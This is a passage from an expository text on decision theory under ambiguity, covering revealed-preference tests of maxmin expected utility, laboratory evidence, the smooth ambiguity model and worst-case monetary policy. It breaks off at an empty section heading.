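Some purchases fit no prior set. If the buyer had instead chosen (10, 2) at 0.5 and (4, 9) at 0.3, the lower end of C would have to be 0.5 and the upper end 0.3, which is impossible. These purchases fail the test because (10, 2) costs 6 at its own prices and only 4.4 at the other prices.

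A risk-neutral buyer would rarely make a purchase as informative as (2, 10). If C runs from 0.3 to 0.5, the buyer takes a sure bundle at any price strictly between those values, and chooses (2, 10) only if the price is exactly 0.5. If payoffs cannot be negative and the price is below 0.3, the buyer spends everything on state 1. Doing so at a price of 0.2 shows only that every prior in C is at least 0.2. The price need not belong to C, because the buyer might have wanted to shift even more of the payoff to state 1 but could not.

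An observer who can set prices could therefore find both ends of C from the prices at which the buyer stops taking sure bundles.

With three states, each informative purchase gives one point of C and a straight line that C does not cross. For the disc considered earlier, the lines from twelve evenly spaced purchases form the twelve-sided figure around it, and the points are the corners of a second figure inside it that has 95 percent of the disc's area.

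Choices between two options reveal even less. If someone chooses an act over a sure amount, the act's expected utility is at least that of the sure amount under every prior in C. Choosing the sure amount shows only that the act's expected utility is no higher under at least one prior. For example, if someone chooses a sure 40 cents over a bet that pays $1 if state 1 occurs, their lower probability of state 1 is at most 0.4, but their upper probability could still be 1. A decision to restrict AI likewise gives only a one-sided bound on the probability of catastrophe.

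### What the test assumes

A list can pass the test even if the buyer doesn't follow the maxmin rule. Chambers and colleagues show that the same condition holds for any buyer whose rankings stay the same when all payoffs are multiplied by a positive number or increased by a sure amount, as long as the buyer always prefers some slightly different bundle. Purchases that fit any such ranking also fit risk-neutral maxmin. An observer therefore can't tell from purchases on ordinary budgets whether a risk-neutral buyer welcomes hedges, and the bounds on C hold only if the observer assumes the maxmin rule.

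Failing the test can also have more than one explanation. Suppose a buyer chooses (2, 10) at 0.5 and (3, 8) at 0.4. Both bundles pay less in state 1, so a maxmin buyer would evaluate both at the highest probability of state 1 in C, which cannot be both 0.5 and 0.4. But the purchases fit *variational preferences*, under which the buyer values a bundle at the minimum, over priors, of its expected payoff plus a penalty that depends on the prior. A buyer with more at stake in state 1 may then use a more pessimistic prior despite its higher penalty. The two purchases pass the weaker test that Chambers and colleagues give for these preferences.

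### Unknown risk aversion

Most buyers are probably not risk neutral, and the observer rarely knows their utility function. If the buyer is risk averse, an extra dollar adds less utility in the state that already pays more. For a bundle with positive payoffs x₁ and x₂ and a smooth utility function u, the best choice satisfies

price of state 1 / price of state 2 = p/(1 − p) × u′(x₁)/u′(x₂),

where p is a minimizing prior and u′ is marginal utility. The price ratio therefore combines the buyer's odds with a ratio of marginal utilities, and the observer sees only their product.

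This makes a large difference to the two purchases (2, 10) and (9, 4). Suppose marginal utility at payoff x is x to the power −r, where r measures *relative risk aversion* and r = 0 means risk neutrality.

| Relative risk aversion r | Prior set that fits both purchases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 to 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 to 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 0.34 to 0.42 |
| 0.35 | 0.36 only |
| Above 0.35 | none |

At r = 0.35, the buyer could be an ordinary expected-utility maximizer who assigns state 1 a probability of about 0.36. Purchases that identify C exactly under risk neutrality then don't show that the buyer perceives any ambiguity.

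Sure bundles are now more informative than unequal ones. A sure bundle pays the same in both states, so the marginal utilities cancel and the normalized price belongs to C whatever the value of r. If a buyer with smooth utility takes sure bundles at normalized prices of both 0.3 and 0.5, the buyer's prior set must contain that whole range.

Chambers and colleagues also have a test for risk-averse maxmin with two states, which Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019) give in a form that a computer can check in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*. The test is to find two values for the odds of state 1, L and H, with L no greater than H, and a marginal utility for each observed payoff that never increases with the payoff. These numbers must satisfy the price equation for every purchase, where the odds are H if state 1 pays less than state 2, L if it pays more, and anything from L to H if the payoffs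 are equal. Taking logarithms turns the search into a linear programme.

The test can also be stated as an axiom about prices and payoffs alone, the *Strong Axiom of Revealed Maxmin Expected Utility*. The observer arranges payoffs from the record in pairs, with the larger payoff first. Each purchase must appear equally often in first and second place, so that the buyer's budget multipliers cancel. The larger payoff in each pair should have the lower marginal utility. Unless the odds can offset this effect, the product of the larger payoffs' prices must not exceed the product of the smaller payoffs' prices. Under expected utility, this must hold whenever state 1 appears equally often in first and second place, because the single prior then cancels. Maxmin requires it for fewer arrangements, because L and H need not cancel.

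In the simplest case, the axiom requires demand to slope downward. If one bundle pays more in state 1 and less in state 2 than another, the relative price of state 1 must be no higher when the buyer chooses the first bundle than when the buyer chooses the second. Expected utility implies the same. Any two purchases that fit risk-averse maxmin with two states also fit a single prior, because a suitable drop in marginal utility can take the place of the gap between L and H. Telling the two theories apart requires at least three purchases, or a state whose probability the buyer knows.

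### Why a riskless position can stay unchanged

Dow and Werlang's investor starts with the same wealth in both states. If the Priors in C give state 1 probabilities from 0.3 to 0.5, the investor neither buys nor sells claims on state 1 while their price is within that range. Risk aversion does not change the range, because marginal utility is the same in both states at the starting point.

An investor with a single prior and smooth utility would choose a sure bundle at only one price. An investor with a single prior could imitate the maxmin investor if utility had a kink at exactly the current level of wealth. Choosing sure bundles at prices of both 0.3 and 0.5 would require marginal utility to fall by about a third at that kink. If the investor did the same at ten different wealth levels, the falls would multiply to reduce marginal utility by a factor of about 69. Choosing sure bundles at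 both prices is therefore much better evidence of ambiguity when it happens at many wealth levels than at one.

Knowing the probability of one state also helps. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) turns Ellsberg's urn into a pair of budgets with three states. State 2 has a known probability of 1/3, while states 1 and 3 share the remaining 2/3 in an unknown proportion. The following prices and payoffs are one instance of the paper's example.

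| Prices of states 1, 2 and 3 | Chosen payoffs |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 6 | 20, 30, 10 |
| 6, 3, 2 | 10, 30, 20 |

In the first budget, swapping the payoffs in states 1 and 2 would save money. If state 1 were at least as likely as state 2, the cheaper bundle would also be at least as good, so a buyer with a single prior must give state 1 a probability below 1/3. By the same reasoning, the second budget requires a probability below 1/3 for state 3. The two probabilities must add up to 2/3, so no single prior fits both choices, whatever the buyer's attitude to risk.

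Maxmin can explain both choices. Let the probability of state 1 range from 1/6 to 1/2, and let marginal utility be 12 for payoffs up to 25 and 9 above that. In the first budget, the minimizing prior gives the three states probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Multiplying these by marginal utilities of 12, 9 and 12 gives the prices, 2, 3 and 6. The second budget works the same way with states 1 and 3 swapped.

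### Exact tests in the laboratory

Chambers and colleagues applied their two-state test to an experiment by John Hey and Noemi Pace. Its 129 participants watched coloured balls swirl in a glass-sided machine called a Bingo Blower but could not count them well enough to work out the probabilities. In each of 76 problems, a participant divided 50 tokens between two colours, or between one colour and the other two together. The value of a token varied with the colour and the problem.

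The researchers divided the problems into six groups according to the colours involved, with 9 to 15 problems in each, and tested each group separately. In each group, between 3.1 and 7.8 percent of participants (4 to 10 people) passed. The pass rate was highest in the group with 9 problems and lowest in the group with 15, which is consistent with a test where one mistake is enough to fail. Expected utility is a special case of maxmin, so its pass rates can't have been higher.

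Echenique and colleagues designed their own experiment around these tests, in which 127 students at the University of California, Irvine, divided 100 tokens between two events in each of 20 problems. In one version, the events depended on the colour of a chip from a bag of 30 red, yellow and blue chips in unknown proportions. In the other, they depended on whether a simulated stock price would rise, fall or stay within a band. Some problems set one of three outcomes against the other two, and others combined the outcomes differently, so the choices had to be consistent across both types.

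| Test | Pass rate, stock price | Pass rate, bag of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Some utility function over bundles | 58% | 67% |
| Expected utility with one prior | 0% | 1.6% |
| Maxmin expected utility | 0% | 1.6% |

A survey of American adults gave similar results. In the 2019 version of the paper, Echenique and colleagues report that 1.4 percent of 501 respondents passed the expected utility test and 1.6 percent passed the maxmin test. In the laboratory and the survey combined, only one person's choices fitted maxmin but not expected utility, a finding the 2021 revision repeats.

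Small mistakes do not account for these failures. Echenique and colleagues calculated how much a participant would have to misperceive relative prices for their choices to fit each theory. For the median participant in the stock task, the error had to vary between problems by a factor of 2.28 under expected utility and 2.26 under maxmin, so allowing a set of priors hardly reduced it. They suggest that people's beliefs may shift with their choices, but not in the pessimistic direction that maxmin requires.

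In the stock task, 92 percent of the participants tended to buy less of a claim when it became relatively more expensive, but not consistently enough to fit expected utility. How far a person's market choices were from expected utility was unrelated to whether they avoided the ambiguous urn in a standard Ellsberg question.

These results are strong evidence against exact maxmin behaviour in such tasks, but weaker evidence against ambiguity aversion. Both tests assume risk aversion or risk neutrality, and no event in either experiment had a known probability. Expected utility can then explain much of what a prior set could explain through changes in marginal utility, so maxmin can improve on it only a little.

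### Estimates with one known probability

*Estimating ambiguity aversion in a portfolio choice experiment* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2014) used the three-state design with a known probability of 1/3 for state 2. Each of 154 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, chose bundles from 50 budgets. A participant could avoid all ambiguity by choosing equal payoffs in states 1 and 3.

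Of the bundles that were not nearly riskless and put something on every state, 32.4 percent had a nearly equal split between the two ambiguous states. For the two pairs that included the state with a known probability, the shares were 26.4 and 28.2 percent. Ordinary risk aversion would lead people to equalize all three pairs, so the excess for the ambiguous pair suggests ambiguity aversion, but it is only 4 to 6 percentage points.

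Ahn and colleagues then estimated a rule that divides the 2/3 probability between the two ambiguous states, giving a share α to whichever pays less. When α is 1/2, the rule is expected utility with equal probabilities for the two states. When α is above 1/2, the rule is the same as maxmin with each ambiguous state's probability ranging from 2(1 − α)/3 to 2α/3. A person with α above 1/2 keeps payoffs equal in the two states as long as the ratio of their prices is between (1 − α)/α and α/(1 − α). At α = 0.6, the person still does this when one claim costs up to 1.5 times as much as the other.

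The median estimate of α was 0.506, which corresponds to a prior set from 0.329 to 0.337. The 95th percentile was 0.706, which corresponds to a set from about 0.20 to 0.47. The data did not rule out α = 1/2 for 101 of the 154 people. Of the rest, 38 were significantly ambiguity averse and 15 were significantly ambiguity seeking. Maxmin cannot explain the choices of those 15.

Ahn and colleagues also rejected α = 1, which they treated as the maxmin case, for every ambiguity-averse participant. But α = 1 is maxmin only with the widest possible prior set, and as they point out, an observer cannot determine α from choices without knowing the set.

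Some of this apparent ambiguity aversion may be *pessimism*, a tendency to give too much weight to low payoffs even when their probabilities are known. When Ahn and colleagues allowed for pessimism as well, the share of people who were significantly ambiguity averse fell from 24.7 to 10.4 percent. Both sets of estimates assume constant absolute risk aversion.

### A test that allows for error

Dembo and colleagues re-examined the choices of the same 154 people without assuming a particular utility function. For each theory, they calculated how much a person's budgets had to shrink before the choices became consistent with it. A score of 0.9 means that the person may have wasted up to 10 percent of each budget through inconsistent choices.

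One of the theories, *probabilistic sophistication*, assumes that a person has a single prior and prefers better distributions of payoffs under that prior, but does not require the person to maximize expected utility.

| Theory | Share of people scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with equal probabilities | 28.6% |
| The rule with α | 39.6% |
| Probabilistic sophistication with equal probabilities | 44.8% |
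| Whichever of the previous two fits the person better | 50.0% |
| A broad class that includes the main multiple-prior models | 68.2% |

Allowing multiple priors fits some people's choices much better. One participant nearly always held equal payoffs in the ambiguous states and a different amount in the known one. This person's choices scored 0.66 for expected utility and 0.85 for the rule with α, close to 0.94, the highest score any utility function could achieve. Across the whole group, the rule with α fitted better than probabilistic sophistication for 42.9 percent of people and worse for 44.8 percent.

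These figures are more favourable to multiple priors than those of Echenique and colleagues, but they do not measure maxmin alone. The rule allows ambiguity seeking, with α below 1/2, and the figure for the broad class is an upper limit on what several models could achieve together. Dembo and colleagues also compared the group with 168 people who knew that each state had a probability of 1/3. The scores for expected utility were very similar in both groups, so ambiguity can't be the main reason that people depart from it. Ambiguity did affect the kind of departure, because other theories that favour better distributions of payoffs had little room to improve on expected utility when the probabilities were known, and more when they were unknown.

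Purchases also reveal less about C if we allow for error. Suppose the risk-neutral buyer of (2, 10) and (9, 4) may waste up to 15 percent of each budget. The lowest expected payoff of each bundle must then be at least 85 percent of its cost, so p must be between about 0.14 and 0.61 for every prior in C. C no longer has to contain the normalized prices. If payoffs cannot be negative, as in these experiments, even a single prior of 0.35 would fit both purchases.

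## Whether the prior set measures belief or caution

Even an observer who has recovered C exactly may not know what determines its size. A person with a wide C may know little about the odds, or may know as much as anyone else and be more cautious. Ghirardato and colleagues cite a study by Fox and Tversky in which 90 pedestrians in Berkeley would pay about $41 on average for two complementary bets on the temperature in San Francisco, but only about $25 for two similar bets on Istanbul. A maxmin model can fit this gap with a wider prior set for Istanbul. The wider set could mean the pedestrians knew less about Istanbul's weather, or became more cautious when betting on an unfamiliar place.

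### The prior set as perceived ambiguity

Ghirardato and colleagues interpret the prior set C as the ambiguity a person perceives. On their definition, Ann perceives more ambiguity than Bob if Bob shares all of Ann's unambiguous preferences. They prove that this holds exactly when the two have the same utility function, up to the choice of zero and unit, and Ann's prior set contains Bob's. A larger set leaves fewer preferences unambiguous because more priors have to agree.

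Ambiguity attitude then enters as a separate quantity. The value V(f) of an act always lies between its lowest and highest expected utility over C, so if these differ there is exactly one weight a(f) between 0 and 1 for which

V(f) = a(f) × (lowest expected utility over C) + (1 − a(f)) × (highest expected utility over C).

A higher weight means more caution. The weight can vary between acts, but it is the same for any two acts whose expected utilities rank the priors in C in the same order. With two states, a person therefore has at most two weights, one for acts that pay more in state 1 and one for acts that pay more in state 2.

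A maxmin chooser has a weight of 1 for every act. On this reading, maxmin choosers are as cautious as anyone with their prior set could be, and they differ only in the ambiguity they perceive and in their utility functions.

Ghirardato and colleagues use an analogy to support reading the prior set C as a measure of belief. The slopes of V give an expected-utility maximizer's beliefs, and C collects the slopes of V for everyone else. But a slope is the rate at which a person trades utility in one state for utility in another, and that rate could depend on caution as well as belief. Ghirardato and colleagues attach no objective meaning to C, and they accept that some readers may want another name for it.

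### The prior set as ambiguity aversion

Ghirardato and Marinacci (1997), in *Ambiguity Made Precise*, compare people by how readily they settle for a sure amount. Ann is more ambiguity averse than Bob if she chooses the sure amount over an act whenever he does. Ann and Bob must have the same utility function, because otherwise the comparison could pick up differences in risk aversion. In their example, two people give each colour in an urn a probability of 1/2, but one has utility x for x euros and the other has utility √x. The second settles for a sure amount more often solely because of risk aversion.

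If Ann and Bob are both maxmin choosers, Ann is more ambiguity averse exactly when her prior set contains Bob's. Comparisons with sure amounts determine the value of every act, so the definition requires that no act be worth more to Ann than to Bob. Containment is sufficient because adding priors to a set never raises the minimum. It is also necessary, by the same separation argument that proves C is unique.

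Epstein (1999), in *A Definition of Uncertainty Aversion*, uses a wider class of reference acts, those that depend only on events the analyst has specified as unambiguous. These include all constant acts, so if two maxmin choosers have the same utility function, the more uncertainty-averse one again has the larger C. The converse holds if both choosers give each unambiguous event the same single probability.

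The two definitions differ over who counts as neutral. Ghirardato and Marinacci count only expected-utility maximizers. Epstein also counts people who have a single prior but give too much weight to low payoffs, since they would do the same if the odds were known.

When one person's prior set contains another's, Ghirardato and colleagues therefore interpret the larger set as more perceived ambiguity, while under the comparative definitions it means more ambiguity aversion. The theorems do not conflict, because Ghirardato and colleagues compare attitudes only between people with the same C, whereas the comparative definitions measure how far ambiguity lowers the value of acts, whatever the reason. Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2019), in *Boolean Representations of Preferences under Ambiguity*, extend the comparison to people who do not always welcome hedges, without requiring the same C. In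 their model, a person finds an act's minimum expected utility over each of several prior sets and values the act at the highest of these minima. A maxmin chooser has only one such set, so the comparison again depends on whether one person's set contains the other's.

### Two belief ranges behind the same choices

Suppose someone believes that the probability p of state 1 lies between 0 and 0.4. They value each act at 0.75 times its lowest expected utility over this range plus 0.25 times its highest. Let an act yield utility a in state 1 and b in state 2.

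- If a is at least b, the worst prior is 0 and the best is 0.4. The act is worth 0.75b + 0.25(0.4a + 0.6b) = 0.1a + 0.9b.
- If b is at least a, the worst prior is 0.4 and the best is 0. The act is worth 0.75(0.4a + 0.6b) + 0.25b = 0.3a + 0.7b.

A maxmin chooser with C = [0.1, 0.3] thinks the probability of state 1 is at most 0.3. Someone who thinks it could be as high as 0.4 can still give every two-state act the same value as the maxmin chooser does, so no choice among those acts would distinguish them. If state 1 were a catastrophe, they would take the same precautions but report different upper probabilities for it.

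In *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*, Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2020) work out every combination of a belief set and a fixed weight α that gives the same preferences. With two states, each belief set is a range of probabilities for one state. If α is above 1/2, all these ranges have the same midpoint, and the width of the range times 2α − 1 is constant.

| Weight on the worst case | Range of beliefs that fits the same choices |
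|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.075 to 0.325 |
| 0.8 | 0.03 to 0.37 |
| 0.75 | 0 to 0.40 |

A lower weight would require a negative probability, so the choices still imply an upper probability between 0.3 and 0.4. This limit no longer holds if the weight can vary between acts. Someone who thinks p could be anything from 0 to 1 makes the same choices if they give the worst case a weight of 0.9 for acts that pay more in state 1 and 0.3 for acts that pay more in state 2.

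Unambiguous preferences always give the range in the first row, because the slopes of V are 0.1 and 0.3 in every case. If the person believes the range in the last row, the recovered set understates the ambiguity they perceive and overstates their caution. Frick and colleagues note a general result by Eichberger and others that, with finitely many states, a fixed weight and more than one prior, the recovered set matches the belief set only if the weight is 0 or 1.

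With more states, some people who weight the worst and best cases do not choose as a maxmin chooser would. Suppose a person knows nothing about three states and gives the worst case a weight of 0.75 and the best case 0.25. A bet on state 1 and a bet on state 2 are each worth 0.25, but a half-and-half mixture of them pays at most 0.5 and is worth 0.125. A maxmin chooser never values a mixture below both of its parts, so no prior set fits this person's choices.

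### Stated information and revealed priors

An observer may know what evidence the person has. *Attitude toward imprecise information* (Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues, 2008) includes this evidence in the model as a set P of probability distributions, which the person learns contains the true one. The person ranks pairs, each made up of an act and a set, so they can compare a bet on black from an urn that is half black with the same bet on an urn of unknown composition.

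Under axioms close to Gilboa and Schmeidler's, the value of act f given information P is

the minimum over p in φ(P) of E_p[u(f)].

The function φ maps the stated set P to the set of priors that the person's choices reveal. Two further conditions ensure that φ(P) lies inside P. First, when P contains a single distribution, the person must value an act only by the probability it gives each outcome. Second, if act f is at least as good as act g under each distribution in P taken alone, f must be at least as good as g under P as a whole.

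If the person was told that p lies in [0, 0.4] and their choices reveal [0.1, 0.3], they have shrunk the stated range by half. Gajdos and colleagues give axioms under which φ always shrinks P towards a central point by the same proportion:

φ(P) = (1 − ε)s(P) + εP.

Here s(P) is the *Steiner point* of P, a kind of centre. For an interval, it is the midpoint. ε measures aversion to imprecision, from 0 for an expected-utility maximizer to 1 for someone who considers the worst case over all of P. In the example, s(P) is 0.2 and ε is 0.5. If the person had instead been told that p lies in [0.1, 0.3], the same choices would imply ε = 1.

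Knowing P also makes it easier to compare people. Gajdos and colleagues call Ann more averse to imprecision than Bob if she prefers a bet with precise odds to the same bet with imprecise odds whenever he does. Under their axioms, this holds exactly when Ann's φ(P) contains Bob's for every P. Each comparison uses the same two prizes, so Ann and Bob need not have the same utility function. They received the same information, so a larger revealed set no longer suggests that Ann had less information.

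But φ reflects how people interpret information as well as how cautiously they respond to it. Someone who hears that between 0 and 40 of the 100 balls in an urn are red may consider the extremes implausible and believe the number is between 10 and 30. This person would also have ε = 0.5. Observing P therefore separates belief from caution only if the person accepts P as it stands.

Varying P can at least test the rule that shrinks it towards its centre. A person with ε = 0.5 who hears that p lies in [0.2, 0.8] should act as if it lies in [0.35, 0.65]. A fixed weight of 0.75 on the worst case predicts the same behaviour, but the two rules make different predictions when there are three colours in unknown proportions. The fixed weight makes a bet on one colour worth as much as a bet on two, since either bet could be certain to lose or certain to win. Shrinking towards the centre makes the bet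 on two colours worth twice as much.

### The smooth model

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, object that a maxmin prior set mixes beliefs with attitude toward ambiguity. Suppose an economist wants to know how an employment contract would change if the worker became more ambiguity averse but still knew as much as the employer. Enlarging the worker's C would not isolate that change, because the larger set could also represent poorer information. Treating C as pure belief doesn't help, because everyone in the model would then have the same extreme attitude toward ambiguity.

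Their alternative, which *Econometrica* published in 2005, gives each prior a probability and values an act at

V(f) = Σ μ(p) · ψ(E_p[u(f)]), with the sum running over the priors p that the person considers possible.

Here μ(p) is the probability that p is the right prior, and ψ is an increasing function. If ψ is a straight line, the person averages the priors and maximizes expected utility under that average. If ψ is concave, the person dislikes a spread in expected utility across the priors, just as a risk-averse person dislikes a spread in payoffs. In this model μ represents belief and ψ represents ambiguity attitude.

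For example, suppose someone thinks p is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4. A bet that pays 1 in state 1 has an expected utility of either 0 or 0.4. With ψ(x) = −exp(−θx), which gives constant ambiguity aversion, the bet is as good as a sure 0.18 when θ = 1, 0.10 when θ = 6.1, and 0.01 when θ = 50. The beliefs stay the same, but as θ grows without limit, the bet's value falls toward 0, the lowest expected utility under the two priors. In this sense, maxmin over a given set is the limiting case of infinite ambiguity aversion.

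To find μ and ψ, Klibanoff and colleagues use *second-order acts*, which are bets on which prior is right. For instance, a manager who hears different probabilities from several experts might bet on which expert is best informed. Choices among lotteries with known odds determine the ordinary utility function u. They assume that people also maximize expected utility when choosing among second-order acts, and these choices determine μ and a second utility function v. They then treat an ordinary act as a second-order act that pays, under each prior, the sure amount that is as good as the act at that prior's odds. ψ converts u into v, and it is concave when a person is more averse to risk about the priors than to risk with known odds.

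### Objections to the smooth model

*A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference* (Epstein, 2010) challenges the claim that the model separates belief (μ) from attitude (ψ). Choices among ordinary acts do not determine μ and ψ. For instance, someone with a straight-line ψ makes the same choices whether they are sure that p is 0.2 or think p is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4. The separation therefore relies on second-order acts, which are bets on which probability law is true. People seldom face such bets outside a laboratory. An investor can bet on an asset's return, but no one settles bets on which probability law generated it.

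Epstein also questions the assumption that people maximize expected utility when they choose among second-order acts. In his thought experiment, a ball labelled r, b or g is drawn from one urn and determines the contents of a second. The second urn gets one ball each of red, blue and green if the label is r, one red and two blue if b, and one red and two green if g. The chooser knows what share of the labels are r, but not how the rest divide between b and g. A person who avoids bets on blue should also avoid bets on the label b, about which they know even less. Yet if the colours are the states, a bet on the label is a second-order act, and the model rules out Ellsberg's choices for such bets.

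Epstein then imagines that the same person learns more about how the labels divide between b and g. A bet on blue should become more attractive, since there is less ambiguity. But b and g remain equally likely by symmetry, so μ doesn't change, and ψ must change to explain the choice. In that case the same person can have a different ψ in each setting, so economists cannot estimate it from urn experiments and then apply it to asset markets. Epstein does accept comparisons between two people who have the same μ in the same setting.

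Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012) reply in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* that the problem comes from Epstein's choice of states. They let a state describe the draws from both urns, so the unknown is how many balls carry each label. In their version the first urn has six balls. Two are labelled r, and the other four can be divided between b and g in five ways. The chance of blue is 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 4/9 or 5/9, depending on the division, while the chance of red is always 1/3. The news that there is at least one b and one g rules out 1/9 and 5/9. This changes μ, but ψ can stay the same. If the person considers all the divisions equally likely and has θ = 5, the news raises the value of a bet on blue from 0.28 to 0.31. A bet on red is worth 0.33 before and after the news. Bets on labels are now ordinary acts with unknown odds, so the person avoids those too.

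This answers Epstein's example, but researchers still need to know which states the person has in mind and to observe bets on the unknown composition. Epstein had anticipated a larger state space and argued that it would make the expected-utility assumption impossible to refute when the first urn exists only in the person's mind. Klibanoff and colleagues respond that experimenters can test the assumption with physical urns, and that the state space should always be rich enough to describe the person's information. The separation is therefore most convincing when someone can eventually check which prior was right.

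In *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, Denti and Pomatto (2022) derive the smooth model from preferences over ordinary acts. They focus especially on the case where a person believes data could reveal the true probability law.

Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji (2019), in *Discriminating Between Models of Ambiguity Attitude*, test whether people attend only to the best and worst cases. Suppose each of two bets has a winning chance of either 0.1 or 0.4, determined separately. A coin toss between the bets wins with probability 0.1 if both chances are low, 0.4 if both are high, and 0.25 otherwise. The coin toss has the same lowest and highest winning chances as either bet alone, so maxmin and fixed-weight choosers see no advantage in it. An ambiguity-averse person in the smooth model prefers it because it makes the extremes less likely. Among participants whose choices responded to ambiguity,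 the study found more support for the class of models that includes the smooth model, especially among the ambiguity averse. This is evidence that people also care about the priors between the best and worst cases, a concern that a maxmin prior set cannot represent.

### Evidence from long-run frequencies

If draws can continue indefinitely under the same conditions, the long-run frequency of state 1 reveals its true chance, so a bet on that chance becomes an ordinary act. Klibanoff, Mukerji and Seo (2014), in *Perceived Ambiguity and Relevant Measures*, use this to identify which chances a person considers possible. Roughly, a chance is *relevant* if the person cares what an act pays when the long-run frequency is at or near that chance.

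Suppose someone thinks the chance of state 1 is either 0 or 0.4 and gives the worst case a weight of 0.75. Klibanoff and colleagues prove that 0 and 0.4 are then the relevant chances. The set recovered from unambiguous preferences instead contains weighted averages of the two, with weights from 0.25 to 0.75, so the probability of state 1 on a single draw runs from 0.1 to 0.3. Raising the weight on the worst case to 0.9 widens this range to 0.04–0.36 but leaves the relevant chances unchanged.

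Attitude also affects the recovered set in the smooth model, as in the earlier examples with two equally likely distributions. If 0 and 0.4 are equally likely and utilities run from −1 to 1, the recovered range widens from about 0.05 to 0.35 when θ = 1 to about 0.01 to 0.39 when θ = 2. This is strong evidence against treating the recovered set as a measure of perceived ambiguity alone.

Klibanoff and colleagues also show that, under mild conditions, if one person is more ambiguity averse than another, both have the same relevant chances. But the conditions exclude exact maxmin choosers. They require that a person always value a better prize at a frequency they consider possible, and a maxmin chooser is indifferent to that improvement if the worst case is at another frequency. One maxmin chooser can count as more ambiguity averse than another even when their relevant chances differ, so for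 them the comparative definition still mixes belief with caution.

### What would settle a given case

Suppose an observer knows only that someone values a bet on state 1 at 0.1 and a bet on state 2 at 0.7, where each bet pays 1. At least four explanations fit these values. The observer could tell them apart by asking what the person would pay for three other gambles: a lottery with a known 20 percent chance of winning 1, a bet on state 1 that pays only 0.1, and a ticket that pays 1 unless the long-run frequency of state 1 is above 0.35.

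| Account | Known 20% chance | Bet paying 0.1 | Frequency ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance is between 0.1 and 0.3; only the worst case counts | 0.20 | 0.010 | 1 |
| The chance is between 0 and 0.4; the worst case has weight 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.25 |
| The chance is 0.2; the person gives too much weight to low payoffs | 0.10 | 0.010 | 1 |
| The chance is 0 or 0.4, equally likely; smooth model with θ = 6.1 | 0.20 | 0.019 | 0.11 |

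A person's choices in the lottery reveal any pessimism unrelated to ambiguity. The smaller bet tests for the smooth model, in which an ambiguity-averse person comes close to maximizing expected utility when little is at stake. The ticket distinguishes the belief range [0.1, 0.3] from [0, 0.4], because only someone who rules out frequencies above 0.35 would consider it a sure win.

No such ticket exists for an event that can happen only once. Frick and colleagues propose also asking which rankings the person finds uncontroversial, as in Gilboa and colleagues' model of objective rationality. For example, the choice might be between a sure 0.35 and a bet that pays 1 in state 1. Someone who believes that p is at most 0.3 finds the sure amount uncontroversially better, while someone who believes that p could be 0.4 may still choose it without finding it uncontroversially better. Frick and colleagues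 prove that these rankings, together with ordinary choices, determine both the belief set and the weight, provided that the person always chooses an act over another when both its guaranteed value and its potential value are better. They suggest that an experimenter could elicit such rankings by charging a small fee for the option to revise a choice later. A person who finds the ranking uncontroversial would have no reason to pay the fee.

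News can also help separate belief from caution. Suppose a signal arrives that is four times as likely in state 1 as in state 2, and the person updates prior by prior. The range [0.1, 0.3] becomes about [0.31, 0.63], so a maxmin chooser now values a bet on state 1 at 0.31. The range [0, 0.4] becomes about [0, 0.73], so a person who gives the worst case a weight of 0.75 values the same bet at 0.18. Frick and colleagues treat this kind of divergence as a problem for theory, because people whose preferences were identical before the news can differ after it. An observer can use the divergence as evidence, but only after establishing how the person updates.

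Each of these methods has a weakness when the event is unique. A cautious person may be slow to call any ranking uncontroversial, and people may form new prior sets after news instead of updating the old ones. An observer can therefore also ask what evidence the person relies on and whether it rules out a probability of 0.4. If the person accepts that the evidence does not rule out 0.4, their upper probability is at least 0.4, and their choices reveal [0.1, 0.3] because they are less than fully cautious.

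## Computing and checking the worst-case model in monetary policy

A policymaker may be unable to say how much of a maxmin choice comes from belief and how much from caution, but can still apply I. J. Good's check and ask whether the least favourable prior is believable. Hansen and Sargent open *Sets of Models and Prices of Uncertainty* with Good's question. Macroeconomists have since applied the idea to central banks, which must set interest rates using approximate models.

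### Finding the least favourable prior

Suppose output is one unit below target, and the central bank doesn't know whether a unit of stimulus closes 0.5 or 1.5 units of the gap. Its loss is the square of the remaining gap. If the bank knew the effect was 1, it would apply one unit. If it thinks the two effects are equally likely, it applies only 0.8 units, because more stimulus also makes the resulting output more uncertain. William Brainard made this case for caution in 1967.

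Chamberlain's algorithm finds the maxmin choice by searching over the weights on a finite list of priors. Here the list has two priors, one that puts all its probability on a weak effect and one that puts it all on a strong effect. For each pair of weights, the computer finds the best amount of stimulus and its expected loss.

| Probability that the effect is weak | Best stimulus | Expected loss |
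|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 1.33 | 0.20 |

The least favourable prior is the one under which the best act has the highest expected loss, and it gives the weak effect a probability of 0.75. The maxmin choice is therefore one unit, which misses the target by 0.5 whichever effect is right. At each step, the search moves weight towards the priors under which the current act does worst. This works because the expected loss of the best act is a concave function of the weights, so any local maximum is also the global maximum.

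To apply Good's check, the bank asks whether it could believe the worst-case prior, under which a weak effect is three times as likely as a strong one. If its evidence points to even odds, the expected loss is 0.25 for the full unit and 0.20 for the cautious choice. But the loss from the full unit is never more than 0.25, while the loss from the cautious choice is 0.36 if the effect is weak. Maxmin removes Brainard's caution here because the worst-case prior favours a weak effect, and a weak effect requires more stimulus.

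The full set of priors is often too large to search, but the minimum worst-case loss can still be bounded. Solving the problem for a finite list of priors gives a lower bound, and the worst-case loss of any particular act gives an upper bound. In Chamberlain's application, which estimates how strongly individuals' outcomes persist over time, the two bounds were fairly close. He also suggests looking for an act that is best under a believable prior and has a worst-case loss close to the minimum, which would save a policymaker from having to choose between the two standards.

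### A penalty for leaving the baseline

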